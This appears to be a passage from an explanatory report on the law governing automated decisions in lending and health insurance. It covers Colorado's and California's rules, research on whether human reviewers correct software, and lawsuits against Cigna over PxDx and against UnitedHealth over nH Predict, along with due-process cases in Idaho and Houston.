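In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the 2024 act. The company and the attorney general jointly asked the federal court to suspend enforcement, and the court agreed on 27 April. The new act has since removed the duties on algorithmic discrimination at the centre of the case, which makes many of xAI's claims moot, according to the National Law Review.

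Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the case was still going in October. Mills describes enforcement as suspended, but the court ordered that suspension before the new act existed. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page still gives 1 January as the starting date. A lender would be taking a considerable risk if it delayed its preparations because of the lawsuit.

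### California's narrower rules

Companies must comply with California's rules on automated decision-making technology from the same day. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care in which software replaces or substantially replaces human judgment. A person can ask how the system reached its result and can opt out of automated decisions. A company does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who has authority to overturn the result.

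The rules cover less than their list of decisions suggests, and most loan refusals and prior authorization denials will fall outside them. They apply only to businesses covered by the state's consumer privacy act (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). That act exempts personal data governed by the federal financial privacy law, which includes most of what a lender collects from an applicant. It also exempts much medical information, and the final rules do not list insurance decisions.

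Colorado's act covers several kinds of data that California's rules exempt, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). It also applies when software only influences a human decision. If an underwriter considers a score and uses her own judgment to refuse a loan, the borrower could ask for a review in Colorado but not in California, even if California's data exemptions did not apply.

### Whether reviewers correct the software

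All of these rights depend on a person noticing when the software is wrong, and experiments give reason to doubt that this will happen. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues in *Radiology*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the ratings were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggested rating was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy among the most experienced fell less, from 82% to 46%.

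By contrast, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, were less likely to follow a family's risk score when a technical fault had made it wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. These staff knew what the caller had alleged, which the score didn't take into account, while the radiologists had only the image that the AI had supposedly rated.

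Neither study tested people who review refusals. But an appeal resembles the hotline more than the mammogram experiment if the patient sends new evidence and explains what she thinks went wrong. A routine first review, in which a physician sees a file and a recommendation to deny, offers fewer prompts to question the recommendation. The high reversal rates in Medicare Advantage also show that reviewers often overturn a first decision when somebody challenges it, though the data don't show which decisions involved software.

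If about nine in ten denials are never appealed, even excellent appeal reviewers will miss most of the software's mistakes, which is a reason not to limit human review to complaints. A health plan could also have reviewers decide a random sample of denied requests each month without seeing the software's recommendations, then compare their decisions with those recommendations.

### When a reviewer needs the old output

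The system that made a decision matters on review mainly when the complaint is about how that system worked. An appeal reviewer can use the patient's chart, the plan's terms and any new evidence from the patient to decide whether the plan covers a scan, even if the plan has deleted the model behind the first denial. Similarly, a credit bureau can check a disputed card balance without the lender's scorecard.

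Colorado's August draft gives the example of a tenant who has always paid on time and never broken her lease, but whose landlord's software predicts that she won't pay rent. The data are correct, so the reviewer suspects a malfunction and audits the software. The audit requires the version that made the prediction, or at least a detailed log. If the landlord can't fix the system, the draft instead requires the reviewer to consider the tenant's evidence afresh.

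In another of the draft's examples, a shopper applies for a store's credit card and the software refuses her. The reviewer confirms that the software worked as intended and that her credit score was below the cut-off, but need not examine the underlying evidence. The reviewer is therefore checking the old decision rather than making a new one. This fits poorly with the act, which requires a reviewer to consider the relevant primary evidence and not to default to the system's output. A shopper whose score is low because of a debt she has since repaid would learn only that the software had applied the cut-off correctly.

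If a person gets an error in their data corrected and asks for reconsideration, the draft requires the company to repeat the decision-making process with the corrected data to see whether the outcome changes. But the draft doesn't specify which version of the model to use, and a retrained model can change the outcome even without the correction, as it did for the applicant with 618 points.

Some courts are also an exception because they ask whether a plan's decision was reasonable on the record it had at the time. A company or agency may also need its old system to find affected people who never complained. After a coding error like the one described to MACPAC, a state could run past requests through both the faulty code and the corrected code to identify everyone whose result changes. It would then have to decide those cases again.

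## What courts have demanded when an automated decision is challenged

A patient who has used up her plan's appeals can sue, but in most ERISA cases the judge reviews the denial based on the *administrative record* (the documents the plan had when it decided) instead of examining her case from scratch. The patient usually can't add evidence to that record, and the plan can't defend its denial with new reasons.

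### Holding a plan to the reasons it gave

In *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges decide for themselves whether a plan owes a benefit, unless the plan document gives its administrator discretion. Many plan documents do, and the judge then overturns a denial only for abuse of discretion, such as contradicting the plan's plain language or failing to gather the necessary facts. If the same company decides claims and pays them, the judge must also weigh that conflict of interest.

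If the patient in the MRI case first produces her missing physiotherapy notes in court, the judge will normally refuse to consider them, though there are exceptions. She therefore needs to send them during the plan's own appeal.

Plans face a matching limit under cases such as *Collier v. Lincoln Life Assurance* (2022), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states. Vicki Collier had claimed disability benefits. In court, her insurer argued for the first time that she wasn't credible and had no objective medical evidence, and the trial judge ruled against her on those grounds. The Ninth Circuit reversed because she had no chance to answer those arguments during the insurer's review.

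A detailed decision record can support a denial letter, but an insurer can't defend a denial with reasons in that record that the patient never saw. In *D.K. v. United Behavioral Health* (2023), the insurer had stopped covering a girl's residential mental health treatment, and its letters didn't engage with her doctors' opinions. To defend the denial, it pointed to its reviewers' internal notes. The Tenth Circuit, which covers Colorado, Utah and four other states, refused to rely on reasoning that the insurer hadn't shared with the family.

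The Ninth Circuit applied the rule to a prior authorization in *Roggenkamp v. Morgan Stanley Medical Plan* (2026). Marc Roggenkamp had asked for surgery to replace two discs in his spine. Cigna, which ran the plan for his employer, repeatedly refused, each time giving the same short statement that there were "not enough studies". It cited only its internal coverage policy, which classes the operation as experimental in every case.

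The plan document defined an experimental procedure differently, as one still undergoing clinical evaluation or without regulatory approval, and it didn't exclude this operation by name. The trial judge applied that definition himself and upheld the refusal. The Ninth Circuit held that he couldn't, because Cigna had never relied on that definition. The court also faulted Cigna for not meaningfully addressing the information Roggenkamp had sent with his appeals. The decision is unpublished and isn't precedent, but it follows the precedent in *Collier*.

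A letter refusing the MRI would have the same weakness if it cited only the plan's imaging guideline. Software makes this mistake more likely, because developers can code a six-week guideline far more easily than a clause about medically necessary services. The software may apply the guideline correctly every time without anyone checking that the guideline matches the plan.

The rule also limits what a plan gains from rerunning an old model. Suppose the plan's denial letter gave too little physiotherapy as the reason, but an attribution prepared for the lawsuit shows that the model gave more weight to the patient's age. The plan can't switch to age as its defence, and the attribution would suggest that the letter omitted the real reason.

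A patient who wins on this ground often gets only another decision. The Ninth Circuit sent Roggenkamp's request back to Cigna about three years after he sued, and Cigna may refuse it again if it can justify the refusal under the plan's definition.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

The issue in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* is whether a doctor who signs off denials in bulk has made a decision. The case concerns PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis"), which Cigna uses to check whether a billed procedure matches the patient's diagnosis. In March 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (2023) that Cigna's doctors were rejecting claims without opening patients' files. A former Cigna doctor told them, "We literally click and submit." Members of employer plans that Cigna administered sued four months later.

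The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied this allegation and denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". It admitted using what it called the PxDx claim review process to decide whether certain services were medically necessary and to speed up payment for common, low-cost tests and treatments.

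The dispute over the word "algorithm" shouldn't matter much, because the members say their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna would have broken the same promise if a clerk had rejected the claims from a printed list and a doctor had signed off without reading them.

Cigna asked the judge to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would violate the law. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on 30 March 2025 in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025).

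Cigna argued that it kept the promise because doctors used PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument even assuming he owed Cigna's reading of the plan the greatest deference. He held that nobody could reasonably read the clause as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The plaintiffs could therefore pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty, the legal duty to run a plan faithfully and according to its terms. If they win, the judge can order Cigna to change how it handles claims.

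The judge also let two plaintiffs rely on a California law that allows only a licensed physician or other competent health professional to deny a claim for lack of medical necessity. He reasoned that a doctor spending 1.2 seconds on each claim couldn't even oversee the algorithm. He found that ERISA doesn't override the California law, because ERISA exempts state laws that regulate insurance. But ERISA also blocks state claims that duplicate or add to its own remedies. Cigna didn't raise that argument, though another insurer still could.

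### How missing letters ended three people's claims

A plaintiff in federal court needs *standing*, which requires an injury that the challenged conduct caused. Cigna argued that three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, lacked standing to challenge PxDx because the company had never used it on their claims.

Cigna's evidence was a sworn statement from one of its medical officers, Julie Kessel. She said that when Cigna denies a claim through PxDx, it sends the patient and the provider a separate letter listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the coverage policy it applied. Cigna had no such letter on file for any of the three, so she concluded that PxDx hadn't reviewed their claims.

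The plaintiffs replied that Cigna routinely fails to disclose its use of PxDx, which would make a missing letter meaningless, but they offered no evidence for this. Because Cigna had backed its argument with evidence, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California applied the summary judgment standard instead of accepting the complaint as true. Under that standard, a party loses a factual point without a trial if it can't produce evidence that raises a genuine dispute. The three plaintiffs lost their claims about PxDx but still had standing to sue for the benefits.

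The reasoning follows from the evidence the judge had. But a missing letter can mean either that the software wasn't used or that nobody sent the letter, and only Cigna's processing logs could show which. A patient who uses her ERISA right to see the plan's records before suing may get the evidence these plaintiffs lacked.

Randall Rentsch said that Cigna sent him a letter in 2016 indicating that PxDx had reviewed his claim. The judge held that his state-law claim came too late because the letter should have alerted him. His fiduciary claim survived because its deadline depended on what he actually knew, and he said he had learned of the practice only from the 2023 article. Cigna later denied sending the letter.

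All six plaintiffs also lost their claim for unpaid benefits, though the judge allowed them to try again. Kisting-Leung had quoted Cigna's coverage policy, which seemed to cover her ultrasound, but the judge said that policy was not the plan. The same distinction had defeated Cigna's defence against Roggenkamp. Both sides have to argue from the plan's terms, and an internal guideline helps their case only if it matches those terms.

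By August 2026 two plaintiffs remained, Rentsch and Samantha Dababneh. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses were also giving evidence for *Snyder v. Cigna*, a parallel PxDx suit in Connecticut. The lawyers proposed a 29 October deadline for the plaintiffs to ask to represent a class of other members, with written arguments on that request continuing until March 2027. The trial is already scheduled for November 2027.

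### UnitedHealth and the nH Predict tool

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* (2026) reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other Medicare Advantage members say the company cut off care on the basis of nH Predict, a tool that compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how long they will need care.

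The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the complaint. Potter explains that the figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appealed. For the reasons given in the last section, a reversal rate among appealed denials can't measure how often the tool is wrong.

#### Which claims survived

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to continue, one for breach of contract and the other for breach of the implied duty of good faith and fair dealing.

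Both claims depend on the Evidence of Coverage, which describes what a Medicare Advantage plan's members are entitled to. In its version, UnitedHealth said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. A court can decide whether the company kept that promise without deciding whether Medicare's rules entitled Lokken to another month of care. When UnitedHealth asked for clarification, Tunheim confirmed that the plaintiffs could rely only on breaches of the document's terms.

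#### What UnitedHealth says the tool does

UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. Its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a care support tool that helps staff and families plan. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physiotherapists, work for UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth and may approve care but not deny it. If they can't tell whether care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, licensed physicians who examine each patient's clinical information individually.

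If physicians made the decisions, the company has a good defence to the contract claims. But a rule that only physicians may deny care doesn't show how they reach their decisions. Potter cites earlier reporting that naviHealth set a 2023 target for keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the tool's projection, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If the plaintiffs can prove this, they can argue that physicians were only confirming the tool's projection.

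#### The discovery order

The two sides then fought over what UnitedHealth had to disclose in *discovery*, the stage at which each party must give the other relevant evidence. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on 9 March 2026, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026):

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | Documents on how it works, its goals and expected benefits, and whether it was meant to supplant physicians; the names of the people who developed it | Its data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines it is based on |
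| Claims handling | Policies and training for skilled nursing facility claims since January 2017 | Policies for types of facility where it doesn't use the tool |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and of medical directors who make recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth staff |
| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's work on the tool; government investigations of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
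| Money | Savings it expected on post-acute care when it bought naviHealth | Its overall value, revenue and profits |

Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to withhold the code and data because she wasn't persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. She didn't rule that they were trade secrets. The case is about who made the decisions. Rerunning nH Predict could show that it projected 19 days for a patient, but not whether a physician weighed that number or simply followed it. Records of targets, pay and discipline are better evidence of that. An insurer would find it much harder to withhold the code and data in a case about whether the tool miscalculated or treated one group of patients worse than another.

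She also left open the main dispute, whether UnitedHealth uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions, writing that this is an argument for later in the case. She cited the Senate investigation into rising denials of post-acute care to explain why older documents were relevant, but she did not find that the software had caused the rise.

#### Where the case stands

UnitedHealth got an extra month, until 29 April, to produce the documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The members have since argued, in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), that they overpaid for their plans because they were buying human review and got nH Predict. This theory would let them claim damages for the whole class without proving that each denial was medically wrong.

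In its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth Group asked in August to add a defence under the filed rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from winning damages by arguing that they should have paid less than a rate filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the company had waited too long. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026) records that Elkins allowed the defence on 1 September without ruling on whether it will succeed. If it does, the members could still seek compensation for the breach itself, but they might have to prove each person's loss.

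The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask the court to certify a class and set the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. At the September hearing, Elkins moved an expert deadline by a month and told the parties to propose new dates for the rest, so the later steps will probably slip too.

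Humana faces a similar class action, *Barrows v. Humana*, filed in federal court in Kentucky in December 2023. naviHealth also supplied the tool to Humana. Potter described the allegations as nearly identical and the suit as still pending in late September 2026. The Minnesota rulings don't bind the Kentucky court, and the members' contract claims will depend partly on what Humana promised in its own documents about who makes coverage decisions.

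### When the decision-maker is a public body

Public bodies have a further duty because the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take someone's property without due process of law. Courts treat many public jobs as property, along with benefits that the law entitles a person to. A public body that takes either away must give the person adequate notice of its reasons and a fair chance to challenge them. Courts have examined algorithms more closely under this duty than in any of the insurers' cases.

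#### Idaho's Medicaid budgets

Idaho used a formula to set a yearly budget for each adult with developmental disabilities who received certain Medicaid services. Some people's budgets fell sharply, and they sued in 2012. The state called the formula a trade secret until the court made it disclose how the formula worked.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that blocked the budget cuts while the case continued, because the state's notices hadn't adequately explained them. In 2016, the trial judge ruled on the evidence and found that the formula set people's budgets arbitrarily, because it was based on unreliable data and the state didn't test it regularly. He also found that the appeal process lacked adequate written standards. The state later settled and agreed to develop a new method.

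The judge objected to the formula itself, so it would not have been a defence for Idaho to show that it could reproduce each budget by running the same formula on the same answers.

#### Houston's teacher scores

Houston's school district rated teachers with a statistical model that estimated how much each had added to pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low scores. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its code secret. Teachers couldn't check the scores they received, and even their union's expert couldn't replicate the calculation with the access he was given.

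The district acknowledged that it couldn't correct one teacher's score without rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and might change everyone else's scores. A teacher who found a mistake might therefore not get it corrected.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal magistrate judge let the teachers' due process claim proceed toward trial, reasoning that they had no meaningful way to verify their scores. But he rejected a separate claim that the model was too irrational for the district to use at all, since a government may lawfully use an imperfect measure. The parties settled that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

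This is the closest any of these cases comes to a duty of reproduction, and the duty would be to let someone outside the organisation repeat the calculation. SAS might have been able to regenerate every score exactly, but a teacher would still have had to take its word for the result. The judge also thought the remedy for secrecy would be to stop using the scores, and that SAS could keep its code secret. The CJEU, by contrast, requires a court or authority to weigh the trade secret against the person's right to an explanation.

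#### Why private companies aren't bound

The Fourteenth Amendment restrains governments, so Cigna or a private lender ordinarily can't violate it. Heavy regulation doesn't change this. In *American Manufacturers Mutual Insurance Co. v. Sullivan* (1999), Pennsylvania law let private insurers withhold payment for injured workers' treatment while a reviewer checked whether the treatment was necessary. The U.S. Supreme Court held that an insurer's decision to withhold payment was its own and not the state's.

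But a government still has this duty when it hires a contractor. Houston was responsible for scores that SAS calculated. In *Catanzano v. Dowling* (1995), the federal appeals court for New York treated private home care agencies' decisions to cut Medicaid services as the state's decisions, because the state had given them that role. A Medicaid patient whose managed care company uses software to refuse treatment may therefore have a constitutional argument that someone in an employer plan lacks.

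For everyone else, the two cases are useful only by analogy. ERISA's "full and fair review" serves much the same purpose as due process, and a judge deciding what it requires of an algorithm could find the Houston reasoning persuasive but would not be bound by it.

### What the rulings prove so far

| Case | Kind of ruling | What it decided | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Collier* and *Roggenkamp* | Appeal decisions | A plan can't defend a denial with reasons it first gives in court | Whether the patient gets the benefit |
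| *Kisting-Leung* | Motion to dismiss, with evidence on standing | A promise that a medical director decides isn't met by pushing a button | Whether Cigna's doctors did only that |
| *Lokken* | Motion to dismiss; discovery order | Members can sue over a promise of human decisions and see documents about the tool | Whether nH Predict made the decisions |
| *K.W.* | Ruling on the evidence | Idaho's budget formula was arbitrary | Nothing about private plans |
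| Houston | Claim allowed to go to trial, then settled | Scores that teachers can't check may violate due process | A final ruling |

No court has yet found that Cigna, UnitedHealth or Humana unlawfully let software deny claims. The 1.2-second review time and the 90% error rate are allegations. Judge Drozd resolved only one factual question about PxDx, and he resolved it in Cigna's favor, finding that Cigna hadn't used the process to review three of the plaintiffs' claims.

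The judge's reading of "medical director" is more than an allegation because it interprets the plan's wording, and he reached it while giving Cigna every benefit of the doubt. Other judges may follow it, though a trial court's ruling doesn't bind them. The ruling also gives plans a practical reason to record what their reviewers read and how long they took, since a company that can show a reviewer spent ten minutes with the patient's chart is much better placed than one that can show only a signature.

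Contract claims are vulnerable because a company can rewrite the contract. If an employer that funds its own plan removed the promise of a medical director's decision, its members would lose the argument that succeeded against Cigna. Neither ERISA's claims regulation nor state law would clearly give them the same protection. Medicare Advantage plans have less freedom to avoid clinical review this way, since the federal rule requiring it applies regardless of the terms in the Evidence of Coverage.

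### Whether patients gain much by winning

Even a patient who wins her case under ERISA may recover little. She can get the benefit the plan owed her, and the judge may also award legal fees or order the plan to change its practices. She generally can't get compensation for harm she suffered while she waited.

In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), Juan Davila's doctor had prescribed Vioxx for arthritis, but his health plan wanted him to try cheaper drugs first. He said one of them had caused severe internal bleeding, and he sued under a Texas law that made health plans liable for careless coverage decisions. The U.S. Supreme Court held that ERISA barred the suit because Congress had meant ERISA's own remedies to be exclusive. An employer plan that wrongly refuses a $1,200 scan usually risks little more than the cost of the scan and legal fees, whereas a lender that breaks ECOA can owe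 damages for distress and punitive damages.

The law professor Jennifer Oliva argues that these weak remedies, together with ERISA's power to override state law, leave coverage algorithms almost unchecked. Her article *Regulating Healthcare Coverage Algorithms in the Shadow of ERISA*, posted in May 2026, proposes that states regulate the software as a product instead of regulating the plans that use it. According to Monahan's favourable review, *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (2026), a vendor would have to validate its algorithm with a specialised state office before selling it, much as makers of high-risk medical devices do with federal regulators. The office would then monitor the product in use, and patients could sue.

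Because the duties would fall on the vendor, Oliva thinks they could avoid ERISA preemption as general product safety laws do, even when employer plans buy the product. She accepts that courts might disagree, but says the law would then still cover other plans, including Medicare Advantage, and miss only self-funded employer plans. That would be a large gap, because most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans.

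Her assumption about Medicare Advantage also looks optimistic, because many of the state-law claims in *Lokken* failed because of federal Medicare law. A vendor could argue that when a state office judges which coverage algorithms are sound, it is regulating how Medicare Advantage plans decide claims.

The surviving claims against Cigna and UnitedHealth are mainly about whether a person made the decision, so either company could win at trial without anyone testing whether its software gives good answers. The proposed validation would test that before any patient was refused. It wouldn't show whether a physician had read a patient's chart, so the promise of human review would still need enforcing separately.
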